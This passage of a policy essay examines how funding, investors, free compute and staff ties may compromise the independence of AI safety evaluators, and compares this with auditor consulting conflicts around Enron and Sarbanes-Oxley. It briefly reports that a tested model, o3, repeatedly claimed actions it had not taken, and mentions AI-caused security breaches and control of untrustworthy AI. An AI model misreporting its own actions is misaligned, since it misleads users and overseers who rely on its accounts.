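OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also became interested in Goodfire. In November 2026, it named Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors, evaluators whose staff work inside a developer with access to internal models or records. The same month, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches.

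A sale at that price would bring Goodfire's shareholders more than four times the February valuation. No plausible assessment fee would matter as much to them, so a promise not to tie fees to results does little to reduce this pressure. Goodfire might soften a finding to keep a buyer interested. Anthropic's stake could create the opposite pressure because Anthropic, though it would profit from a sale, might also benefit if Goodfire embarrassed a competitor. None of this shows that Goodfire's judgment has suffered. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained that OpenAI's program gives assessors less access than Altman had promised, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still described the four partners as credible.

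The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. For a company in Goodfire's position, such rules would have to cover shareholdings and takeover talks as well as fees.

### Standards, audits and insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells audits and insurance to reassure businesses that are afraid to use AI agents. The audits check agents against AIUC-1, a standard the company wrote, and the insurance covers losses that agents cause. InsurTech Analyst's *InsurTech startup AIUC launches with $15m seed funding* compares the standard to SOC 2, a widely used type of report on how well a company protects its customers' data. Companies that make agents can buy the insurance to protect their business customers.

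AIUC has close ties to Anthropic and to safety research. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was Anthropic's first product hire and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025). Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC's first round of $15 million (Fortune, 2025). The round valued AIUC, also a public benefit corporation, at about $57 million, according to Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*. By September 2026 it had raised $40 million, according to Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026).

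Insurance could make an assessor more careful. An auditor that wrongly approves an unsafe agent may mainly damage its reputation, but an insurer has to pay the claims. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, argues that an insurer that prices these risks will discipline companies faster than "any framework document". An insurer has a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately, because it loses money if it sets its prices too low and loses customers to cheaper competitors if it exaggerates the danger.

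This incentive works only for losses the insurer would have to cover. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC's policies cover up to $50 million and that outside insurers back them. If those insurers carry most of the losses, AIUC loses less from a lenient audit, although the insurers could stop working with a careless partner. The coverage limit is a bigger problem for extreme risks. Neely describes AIUC's premise as the possibility that a $20 coding agent could do $200 million of damage, four times the limit. The insurer pays nothing for damage beyond the limit, so insurance gives AIUC a stronger reason to study common, moderate failures than the catastrophic ones that concern many alignment researchers. Insurers also need past claims to set prices well, and there are none for kinds of disaster that haven't happened.

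### FAR.AI's 10% limit

FAR.AI relies on philanthropy but also does paid consulting for developers. Its policy, published in *We are committed to transparency*, limits money from for-profit AI developers to 10% of FAR.AI's total revenue in any year. Money from charities acting on a developer's behalf counts toward the limit.

The limit applies to all developers together, so it is much stricter than a 10% limit on each client. If FAR.AI raised $9 million from donors and governments, it could accept at most $1 million from developers, and it would lose at most a tenth of its revenue if they all left at once.

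Like Apollo, FAR.AI charges developers market rates where practical. Governments, standards bodies and nonprofits may pay less or nothing.

FAR.AI also promises to disclose the fraction of its revenue that comes from consulting for developers. The policy gives only an upper limit, so the actual share could be 1% or 9%. This uncertainty matters less than it would at most evaluators, because even the maximum share is small.

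Under the policy, FAR.AI also keeps the right to publish insights from its paid work as long as they reveal nothing confidential, and it has turned down contracts that would have restricted this right. Turning down a contract gives up revenue, so these refusals are better evidence of independence than the promise alone. FAR.AI may withhold a finding to prevent harm, for instance until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from competition. It does sign nondisclosure agreements and may give the client ownership of the work. It often cannot discuss its tests of unreleased models, though it refuses any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on public ones.

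The limit does not reduce developers' control over access to their models. It also doesn't cover government contracts, such as FAR.AI's work for the European AI Office, and a government can prefer some findings to others.

Few evaluators could adopt FAR.AI's limit without changing how they are funded. A company that relies on testing fees doesn't have nine dollars of other income for each dollar from developers. If every evaluator adopted the limit, donors and governments would have to pay for far more of the testing, or evaluators would have to earn the money from other customers. A company like Apollo could in principle meet the limit by selling enough monitors to ordinary businesses.

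### How each kind of income creates pressure

When an evaluator charges a one-off fee for each test, the pressure comes from its hope of another contract, especially if it has hired people expecting one. Each test is a new purchase, so the developer can also narrow the questions or choose another evaluator each time.

Subscriptions bring steadier income, and a seller soon builds its budget around them, so a developer that can cancel at short notice has more power over the seller than one that buys an occasional test. A long contract that the developer cannot cancel can reduce that power. A seller with two years left on such a contract is safer than a tester who needs new work every few months. But a subscription to a monitor also creates a threat of self-review.

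A bank that subscribes to a monitor for its coding agents has little reason to want flattering reports about the agents' underlying models, and may want to know their faults before relying on them. It is more likely to ask for product improvements, such as fewer false alarms, lower costs and more features for everyday problems. Income from subscriptions gives the seller more freedom to criticize developers, but it can lead engineers to work on whatever subscribers complain about most.

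Investors usually care more about growth than about any single finding. When Irregular raised its $80 million, investors valued it at $450 million, according to a source close to the deal cited in *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025). If its "millions" in annual revenue meant less than $10 million, that valuation was more than 45 times its revenue. Irregular would have to grow many times larger to justify that price, and a handful of developers may not need enough testing to support that growth. The investors therefore have a reason to push for products that it can sell more widely. They could also profit from a sale of the company, and Goodfire's case shows that the buyer might be a developer.

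Some investors own shares in more than one assessor. Juniper Ventures has invested in both Apollo and Goodfire, and Wing Venture Capital in both Goodfire and Gray Swan. These investors probably have little influence over particular tests, but a second opinion is a little less independent when the two assessors share an investor.

### Why many small customers reduce fee dependence

Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year in equal parts from four developers. If one leaves, the evaluator loses a quarter of its income and probably has to lay off staff. Every developer knows this, so each can put pressure on the evaluator without explicitly threatening to leave.

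Now suppose that the evaluator earns $500,000 from one developer and $50,000 from each of 190 other companies. Its total income is the same, but losing the developer would cost it 5% of that income, and losing any other customer would cost it 0.5%. If it published a harsh report and the developer left, it could replace the lost income with ten new customers at $50,000 each.

The second evaluator is also less likely to lose many customers at once. The four developers compete with each other, but they may all dislike the same finding, such as that a safety method they all use doesn't work. The 190 companies come from different industries and don't share an interest in protecting developers. But they all rely on the monitor, so many could leave at once if they learned it had missed a serious failure.

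A customer count doesn't show how much an evaluator depends on its largest customers. If Gray Swan had 20 customers who all paid the same, each would provide 5% of its revenue, but if three developers provided half the revenue, they would average about 17% each. An evaluator could show its dependence on fees much better by publishing the share of revenue that comes from its largest client and the share from all developers combined.

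Small customers are also expensive to find and serve. An evaluator can negotiate with four developers through a few senior researchers, but it needs salespeople and support staff for 190 companies. Gray Swan plans to spend part of its $40 million funding round on selling its products more widely. Snowflake, a data company whose investment arm joined the round, now offers Gray Swan's protection within its own platform. This expansion could bring in many customers who have no stake in what Gray Swan finds about a developer's model. But investors are paying for it, so for some years Gray Swan may face more pressure to grow even as it depends less on developers.

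## Are donor-funded evaluators free of financial pressure?

An evaluator can avoid many of these pressures by selling nothing. METR, the research group whose early trials of GPT-4 and Claude some people mistook for audits, relies almost entirely on donations. It doesn't charge developers for its assessments, so it has no fees to lose. But it still needs developers to give it access, and some of the money available to evaluators comes from people who got rich from AI.

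### How METR pays for its work

METR became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Its first large institutional funding came the next year through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED. Its listed donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled funds and UK AISI. A contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks provides a small part of its income. It has accepted no funding from AI companies.

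METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is roughly nineteen times the total of Open Philanthropy's two grants to Apollo. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reports that METR had about 35 employees in September 2026. If each cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, the commitments would pay for about four years at that size. An evaluator with so much money promised can probably risk annoying any one donor.

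METR needs to raise as much as it does partly because AI developers pay so well. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explained in 2025 that checking developers' safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for those developers. METR has to compete for them, and its fundraising limits how many it can hire. METR's *Careers* page now advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. Developers therefore influence METR's budget without paying it anything, because METR has to raise more money whenever they increase salaries.

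### Gifts from developers' employees

Barnes wrote in the same 2025 appeal that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". One of her examples was that METR would accept donations from individual employees of AI developers, though not from senior decision-makers. These donations had to make up less than half of its funding.

That limit was loose, because an organization that received 40% of its money from developers' staff would have met it and could still have lost much of that money by publishing a report that the staff thought unfair. Many employees acting separately are less of a threat than one company that can cancel a contract, but colleagues often share a view of their critics.

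*Why donate?* now states that METR cannot accept donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. This also rules out donations that an employee asks a charitable fund to send. The new rule is expensive for METR because Anthropic's employees are about to have far more to give away.

### A test for conflicts among staff

Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR asks staff to imagine publishing the full details of any potential conflict, together with what the people concerned contributed to an assessment. They then consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the result (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). This test is close to the accountants' standard of independence in appearance. METR promises to mitigate conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments.

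METR applies the test itself, so its staff have to guess how much an outsider would mind. They may well underestimate this, because ties that are normal in a small field can look strange to outsiders. In one disclosure, METR wrote that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosted some of those companies' staff. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that an accounting firm with similar ties would probably have to decline the audit.

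The comparison is fair as a point about appearance but weaker as evidence about METR's findings, and Gyges gives no example of a finding that friendship changed. Still, refusing fees does not remove the risk that familiarity will bias an evaluator.

### Transluce, a nonprofit with a product

Transluce shows that a donor-funded evaluator can also sell products. Its software, Docent, helps people search and analyze the long records that AI agents produce. By the time Transluce appealed for funding on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, more than 25 organizations had used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and Apollo.

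Earned revenue then made up about 20% of Transluce's funding. It was trying to raise $11 million that year and hoped donations would give it time to turn its earnings into a sustainable business. In the long run, donors would help pay for public-interest work "even when commercial incentives diverge". This arrangement is more modest than Apollo's, since Transluce has no shareholders expecting a large return. But Transluce planned for the commercial share to grow, and a nonprofit that pays salaries from sales can become as dependent on its customers as a company can.

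Docent also creates a possible self-review threat. Anthropic used it in the safety analysis of Claude 4 before release, so if Transluce assessed that analysis, it would be judging work done partly with its own tool. Transluce reduces the problem by building its tools in the open, where others can check them. It has also published unfavorable findings about OpenAI's o3, which it tested before release and found persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. Transluce says its report drew more views on social media than OpenAI's announcement of the model.

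Transluce set up the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for access, transparency and independence in outside evaluations, and METR contributed to it. The standard therefore comes from organizations that would have to meet it. Professions often begin by writing their own standards, but critics have reason to read the details closely.

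*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists several gaps in the standard. Its employment check misses people who recently left a developer, consulted for one or have a job offer pending. An evaluator must disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but the standard doesn't expressly bar the competitor from controlling the evaluator. The standard also doesn't make donors' stakes in AI companies public. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father has invested in the company. Halfway through the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

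The story is a caricature, but it is useful because each tie passes through a relative or a charity. A rule that covers only shares the evaluator owns or fees it receives would allow all of them.

### Government institutes

UK AISI has public funding, so it can hire testers without charging developers or applying to foundations. But METR names the institute as both a donor and a partner, which would give METR a conflict of interest if it were asked to review the institute's methods. The British government asked SaferAI to do such a review.

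Governments that fund evaluators have their own interests. A government may want AI companies to invest in the country, and ministers can cut the budget of an institute that embarrasses them. A harsh finding about a developer might be unwelcome just after the government has announced a partnership with that company. These pressures are plausible, though outsiders would find it hard to get evidence that they have changed a test result.

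The European AI Office is a different kind of public funder, because it supervises the models its contractors study. It pays METR, Transluce and FAR.AI for technical help. A contractor that relied heavily on this income might adopt the regulator's priorities, including its preference for work on risks the law already covers. METR's contract is too small a share of its income for this to be a serious worry.

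A public institute's biggest advantage over a charity would be a legal right to test unreleased models. Without that right, it has to ask developers for permission, as METR does.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

In late 2025, METR wrote on its homepage that outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and commitments on access, and that it had none yet. Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. But METR's largest published assessment of 2026 predates that access, and its account of the process describes how an evaluator behaves when it needs a developer's goodwill.

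The assessment covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of unpublished information. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what could become public, and then wrote the joint report. The companies had no right to approve the final text, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements.

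METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that any participant could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its unpublished information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. This could make the industry look better than it is, since a company that disliked its private report would have had the most reason to withdraw.

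Participants could also remove or anonymize unpublished details about themselves. METR told readers about these redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that this judgment was subjective. It did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details.

METR says that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the process. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

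A careful author should cut weak and marginal claims, so the last decision was ordinary editing if METR would also have cut a flattering claim of the same quality. If it applied the stricter test only to criticism, the report would favor the companies even if every sentence in it were true. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer disclosure standards.

One reader replied that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That may be changing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that the company has signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. After such a pledge, losing a respected evaluator becomes embarrassing. But Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to several other organizations.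 A developer with more evaluators to choose from has less to fear from one that leaves in protest.

Product sales would not solve this problem. A company with a thousand customers for its monitor still could not test an unreleased model if its developer refused access, although the company could more easily survive the refusal and write about something else.

### Free computing

Developers don't pay METR, but several give it free tokens to run their models. METR describes the amount as significant and uses the tokens for engineering and general research as well as evaluations. Barnes listed this free access among conflicting incentives and noted that some developers provided it even when METR was not evaluating anything for them.

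Gyges regards the tokens that developers give METR as a form of income, since tokens are the main thing developers sell. Gyges estimates that they would bring in many millions of dollars if METR could resell them, but this is a guess, and METR would never resell them. A better measure of their value is what METR would have to spend if the gifts stopped, which could still be a large sum.

Free tokens used to test the donor's own model seem fairly harmless, because an evaluator needs access to the model just as an auditor needs access to a company's records. Tokens that METR uses to write its own software are closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to buy them. Anthropic said in an October 2026 statement that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. An evaluator that relies on that company's free tokens for its daily engineering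 does not fully meet that standard.

METR could probably solve the financial part of the problem, though it cannot buy access to a model that isn't for sale. With $71 million in commitments, it could buy tokens for ordinary work at the public price, or publish the value of the tokens it receives.

### Staff who come from developers and may return

An evaluator's staff can have financial interests that don't appear in its accounts. A former employee of a developer may still own shares in it, and someone who hopes to work there later may avoid offending a future manager. Bak-Coleman traces the careers of people who have moved between AI companies, the charities that fund safety research, and the evaluators. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures".

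The oil comparison leaves out one reason people move from developers to evaluators, which is that few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of those who do learned it at a developer. An evaluator that refused to hire them would look more independent but might miss more problems. Some former employees are also harsh critics of the companies they left.

Jobs that staff might take later are harder to deal with than shares they already own. An evaluator can ask an employee to sell shares, but it can't easily find out whether they would like to work for Anthropic in two years. Donors can reduce the temptation by paying for competitive salaries, as METR's donors now do, but they can't match the shares in a fast-growing company that a developer may also offer.

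### A few large donors

An evaluator that relies on one foundation may be as dependent as one that relies on one developer, though a foundation has less reason to want a developer's model to pass. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest donor in the field. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, estimates that it supplies 30–40% of tracked AI safety funding. The estimate is rough, because the article gives the same total, $336 million, for both AI safety grants since 2017 and grants to all causes since 2011.

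Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may mean only that no new grant arrived, since charities often record a grant that covers several years as revenue in the first one. Even so, an organization with income this uneven depends on a few decisions by a few people.

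A large donor also influences which organizations exist. The founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project, said the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them" after Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million. He has reason to resent the decision, which may have been correct. But an evaluator in a field with few donors often has no other donor to approach after a rejection, whereas a company can try other customers.

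METR has reduced this risk more than most by having many donors, some of them, such as Pew, outside the usual AI safety network. Gyges replies that $10 million of METR's recent money still came indirectly from Coefficient Giving, through a RAND program it had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but concedes that this can't be proven. If the $10 million was part of the $71 million, it was about a seventh of the total.

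### Donors whose wealth comes from AI

A donor can also own part of the company being evaluated. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. A reader who suspected bias would expect the top ranking but not the falling score, so neither is good evidence about the effect of Tallinn's money.

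Tallinn also funded a 2025 grant to METR through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* puts it at $548,000, including matching funds. That is less than 1% of what METR raised in the six months to August 2026, so METR could lose such a donor without much trouble.

Funders can also have personal ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The newsletter found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

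Some investors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles, so they no longer profit personally when the price rises. Bak-Coleman thinks this is not enough, because the public must still trust a system in which AI wealth funds the evaluation of AI. The charity's budget also still depends on the shares. Suppose a foundation's assets consist of $1 billion of a developer's stock, and it gives away 5% of them each year. If the stock falls by 10%, its annual giving falls from $50 million to $45 million. One evaluator would bear only a small part of that loss, so its incentive to protect the share price is weak. The foundation, which chooses the evaluators, has an incentive ten or a hundred times stronger.

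### What Anthropic's stock market listing changed

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, and it matches some employees' gifts up to three to one.

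The listing gave these promises a market price and made it possible to turn them into cash. Most of the cash hasn't arrived, and many employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. As Canelakes (2026) emphasizes in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, the founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable. Its value also changes daily with the share price, and much of the money may go to causes such as global health and animal welfare.

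Even a small part of this money would transform the funding of evaluators. The founders' pledge alone is nearly 1,600 times what METR raised in its best-documented six months. METR's rule bars direct gifts from Anthropic's staff, including its founders. It is less clear whether the rule covers gifts from former employees, or from a pooled fund that accepts an employee's money and then chooses METR without being told to. METR already receives grants from pooled funds, so it may soon have to ask them where their money comes from.

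Evaluators without such a rule could accept the gifts and grow quickly. METR would then compete for staff with organizations funded by Anthropic's wealth, as well as with Anthropic itself. Refusing the money will be harder in 2027 than it was when few employees could give much.

### Does free testing subsidize developers?

The first argument against METR's approach is that AI developers should pay for their own evaluations. Anthropic is worth more than a trillion dollars, and charities are paying to check its safety claims. FAR.AI charges developers "to avoid subsidizing private actors", according to *We are committed to transparency*. Foundations that pay for testing commercial models also have less money for research with no possible customer, such as the theoretical work that Hobbhahn would leave to philanthropists.

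The strength of this objection depends on who benefits from the work. If a developer needs a test to sell its model, it should pay for the test as it pays for its lawyers. But METR's joint report answered questions that METR had chosen, for readers outside the companies. Donors paid for public information, and a developer that paid might have wanted more say over the questions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes a simple rule, under which METR accepts no compensation for any of its risk assessments, including those it carries out with a developer's help.

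The objection about size is harder to answer. Gyges points out that Anthropic has thousands of employees and METR has about 35, only some of whom evaluate models. Developers release new models every few months, and several want outside reviews at once. Fees would grow with this demand because each new test's fee would cover its cost, while donations grow only when a donor decides to give more.

METR's $71 million shows that philanthropy can pay for one large evaluator, and after Anthropic's listing it may be able to pay for several. But much of the new money would come from the people whose company needs evaluating. An evaluator that wants to grow without developers' fees or AI wealth has to rely on governments, older foundations or customers for a product. Customers such as banks or hospitals may be the least conflicted of the available sources, which supports Apollo's choice, provided the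 product doesn't displace the research.

| Organization | Legal form | Main sources of money | Developer money | Product or service sold | Stated safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | PBC | Fees, investors, some grants | Market-rate fees, with no public cap | Watcher, evaluations | No fees tied to results; no separate grants or investments from developers it evaluates |
| Irregular | Company | Fees, investors | Testing fees | Tests and safeguards | OpenAI, a client, does not tie payment to results |
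| Gray Swan | Company | Customers, investors | Developers are among its customers | Shade, Cygnal | OpenAI, a client, does not tie payment to results |
| Goodfire | PBC | Investors, commercial partners | Investment from Anthropic | Interpretability tools | OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |
| AIUC | PBC | Audits, insurance, investors | Personal investment from an Anthropic co-founder | Audits and insurance | Insurance pays for losses that agents cause, up to $50 million |
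| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Donations, government contracts | At most 10% of revenue | Consulting | Revenue cap; keeps the right to publish insights |
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations | No payments, but free tokens | None | Refuses gifts from developers' employees; discloses unresolved conflicts |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Donations, with about 20% earned | Developers use Docent | Docent | Helped create the AEF-1 standard |
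| UK AISI | Government body | Public funds | Not a main source | None | Outside review of its risk assessment methods |

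## What happened when auditing firms sold consulting to the companies they audited?

Accounting firms have sold consulting and other work, known as non-audit services, to the companies they audit for decades, long enough for researchers to measure some of the effects. This is the closest established parallel to an AI developer paying one organization for both a safety assessment and a monitor. One of the largest audit firms collapsed after a scandal in which consulting fees seemed to play a part, and Congress then banned auditors from selling many of these services to the companies they audit. Yet most early studies found no sign that consulting made audits worse.

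### How consulting outgrew auditing

American securities law requires listed companies to have an independent auditor certify their accounts, and the company pays the auditor. Since every listed company already has an auditor, an auditing firm that wants to grow quickly has to sell something else. Between 1993 and 1999, the use of non-audit services rose by 26% a year, against 9% for audits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. At those rates, non-audit services quadrupled in six years while audits grew by about two-thirds.

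Arthur Andersen was one of the Big Five, the firms that audited nearly all large American companies. It also owned the profession's largest consulting business until August 2000, when an arbitrator let the consultants leave. They renamed their firm Accenture. *The Collapse of Arthur Andersen* (2009) reports that Andersen had asked for $14.6 billion in compensation, about $7.7 million for each of its 1,900 partners. It got the Andersen name back and roughly $1 billion that the consultants had already set aside. Andersen still employed other consultants and presumably now had more reason to sell their services to audit clients.

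Outsiders used to know little about how much auditors earned from selling other services to the companies they audited. When the SEC was drafting new rules in 2000, its data suggested that only a little over a quarter of audit clients bought non-audit services. Starting in February 2001, the new rules required companies to disclose the fees. More than 95% of the roughly 3,000 companies in one early sample had bought such services from their auditor, and the average company spent about as much on them as on the audit.

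### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy company, paid Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Sustainability Reports' *IRRC Finds Companies Pay High Proportion of Non-Audit Related Fees to Auditors* lists the five companies in one study that paid the most for their audits that year.

| Company | Auditor | Audit fee ($ million) | Total fees ($ million) | Non-audit share |
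|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste Management | Andersen | 48 | 79 | 39% |
| Citigroup | KPMG | 26.1 | 50.8 | 49% |
| Enron | Andersen | 25 | 52 | 52% |
| General Electric | KPMG | 23.9 | 103.6 | 77% |
| J.P. Morgan Chase | PwC | 21.3 | 105.5 | 80% |

The share of Enron's auditor fees that went to non-audit work was close to the national average and far below the share at General Electric or J.P. Morgan Chase. A regulator looking for suspiciously high shares would have investigated many other companies first.

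Andersen had seen problems at Enron for years. In 1997 it suggested corrections to Enron's books that added up to nearly half of the company's net income, but treated them as immaterial, according to The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America*. By February 2001 Andersen's partners were worried about Enron's deals with partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. At a meeting that month, described by Fox News (2015), they discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and how much he earned from the partnerships. They decided to keep Enron as a client. They thought they could manage the risks and estimated that its fees could reach $100 million a year.

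In October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity, and the SEC opened an inquiry the next day. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December. Andersen staff had destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

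The partners clearly had future fees in mind, but the case doesn't isolate the effect of consulting. The audit alone brought in $25 million a year, enough to make Enron one of Andersen's largest clients, so a firm that sold only audits would also have wanted to keep Enron.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, just after the telecommunications company WorldCom, another Andersen client, went bankrupt. Much of the Act's section on auditors revived older proposals. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman until early 2001, had spent years trying to stop auditors from selling non-audit services to their clients. He settled for a narrower rule in November 2000, according to *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005). The rule banned nine services, seven of which the SEC or the profession already restricted.

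The Act's list of banned services includes two that Levitt had failed to ban: designing and installing a client's financial information systems, and internal auditing, which is the checking a company does of its own records and controls. An auditor who provides either service may later have to judge its own work, which is the simplest form of the self-review threat. The list also includes bookkeeping, valuations, actuarial work, investment banking, and legal advice unrelated to the audit.

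An auditor may still sell tax advice and other services that the Act doesn't ban, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. The committee's members are directors who are independent of management and take no consulting fees from the company. The Act also gave the committee the power to hire and pay the auditor, so the executives who prepare the accounts no longer choose the auditor.

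Other provisions deal with personal ties. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both be replaced after five years, according to a summary of the Act by SailPoint, a software company. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. This cooling-off rule doesn't cover auditors who take less senior jobs at the client. Congress considered making companies change audit firms, not just partners, but ordered only a study of the idea.

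Accounting firms can still sell consulting services, such as a new computer system, to any company they don't audit, and the large firms have rebuilt big consulting businesses this way.

### DeAngelo's account of independence

Long before Enron, economists had a theory of when an auditor would give in to a client. In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) argues that an auditor who already knows a client has an advantage over rivals, who would have to spend time and money learning how the company works. The current auditor can therefore charge more than its costs and still keep the job. It loses this extra profit if the client leaves, which gives the client bargaining power.

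But the auditor's other clients give it a reason to be honest. If people discover that it approved false accounts, those clients may leave too, because its signature no longer reassures investors. The auditor would then lose the future profits it expected to earn from them. A large firm has more of these profits to lose and depends less on any one client, so DeAngelo concluded that large firms should be more independent.

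Suppose an auditing firm makes an annual profit of $0.8 million from auditing a client and $1.2 million from consulting for it. At a 10% discount rate, a steady annual profit is worth today ten times its yearly amount. Keeping the client is therefore worth $8 million if the firm sells only the audit, and $20 million if it also sells consulting.

The client now threatens to leave unless the auditor approves a false report. The auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will find out, in which case it would lose other business worth $120 million, so the expected loss from approving the report is $12 million. An auditor that cares only about money refuses if it sells only the audit, because refusing would lose it $8 million. If it also sells consulting, refusing would lose it $20 million, so it signs.

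The result changes if the other clients also buy consulting. The $120 million could be the value of 15 other audit clients at $8 million each. If all 15 bought as much consulting as this client, the auditor would have $300 million at stake. The expected loss would rise to $30 million, again more than the $20 million it would lose by refusing. In this model, consulting is dangerous mainly when one client buys much more of it than the others.

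The example also assumes that the client will certainly leave if the auditor refuses to sign. If the client might be bluffing, the auditor should sign only if it thinks the chance of losing the client is above 60%, since 60% of $20 million is $12 million.

Andersen had a very large bond and lost all of it. One explanation is that the people making the decisions had different incentives from the firm as a whole. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, pointed out that local offices negotiate with clients and sign the reports. They studied 6,747 American companies and the 499 Big Five offices that audited them. Each firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the sales the firm audited nationally, but an average client accounted for about 8% of its local office's total.

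Reynolds and Francis studied 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, any of which might have deserved a going-concern warning, a statement that the auditor doubts whether the company can survive another year. Companies that were large relative to the office auditing them were more likely to receive a warning, and they also had less freedom to adjust their reported profits. If dependence on fees made auditors lenient, these clients should have been treated most gently. Reynolds and Francis think auditors were protecting themselves, because a failed audit of a large company does more damage to a firm's reputation and leads to larger lawsuits. Their study did not examine consulting, though Francis sent it to the SEC as evidence against the proposed restrictions.

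### Did consulting make audits worse?

Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs that an auditor has been too accommodating. One sign is that a company meets analysts' profit forecasts exactly, or beats them by a cent, more often than chance would explain. Another is unusually large discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that hasn't yet arrived as cash, and the discretionary part is the difference between a company's actual accruals and the amount a statistical model predicts as normal for its industry.

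The 2001 fee disclosures made large studies possible. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson used them to study 3,074 non-financial companies in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*. Companies that paid high non-audit fees had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to meet a forecast or beat it by at most a cent. A typical company's chance of doing so was 8% higher if its share of non-audit fees was in the top quarter rather than the bottom quarter. The researchers found no link between these fees and a third sign of earnings management, a small increase in profit over the previous year.

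High audit fees were associated with less manipulation of profits, the reverse of the pattern for non-audit fees. This fits poorly with the simplest version of DeAngelo's theory, in which a dollar of audit profit should tempt the auditor as much as a dollar of consulting profit. But a high audit fee may also reflect more hours spent checking.

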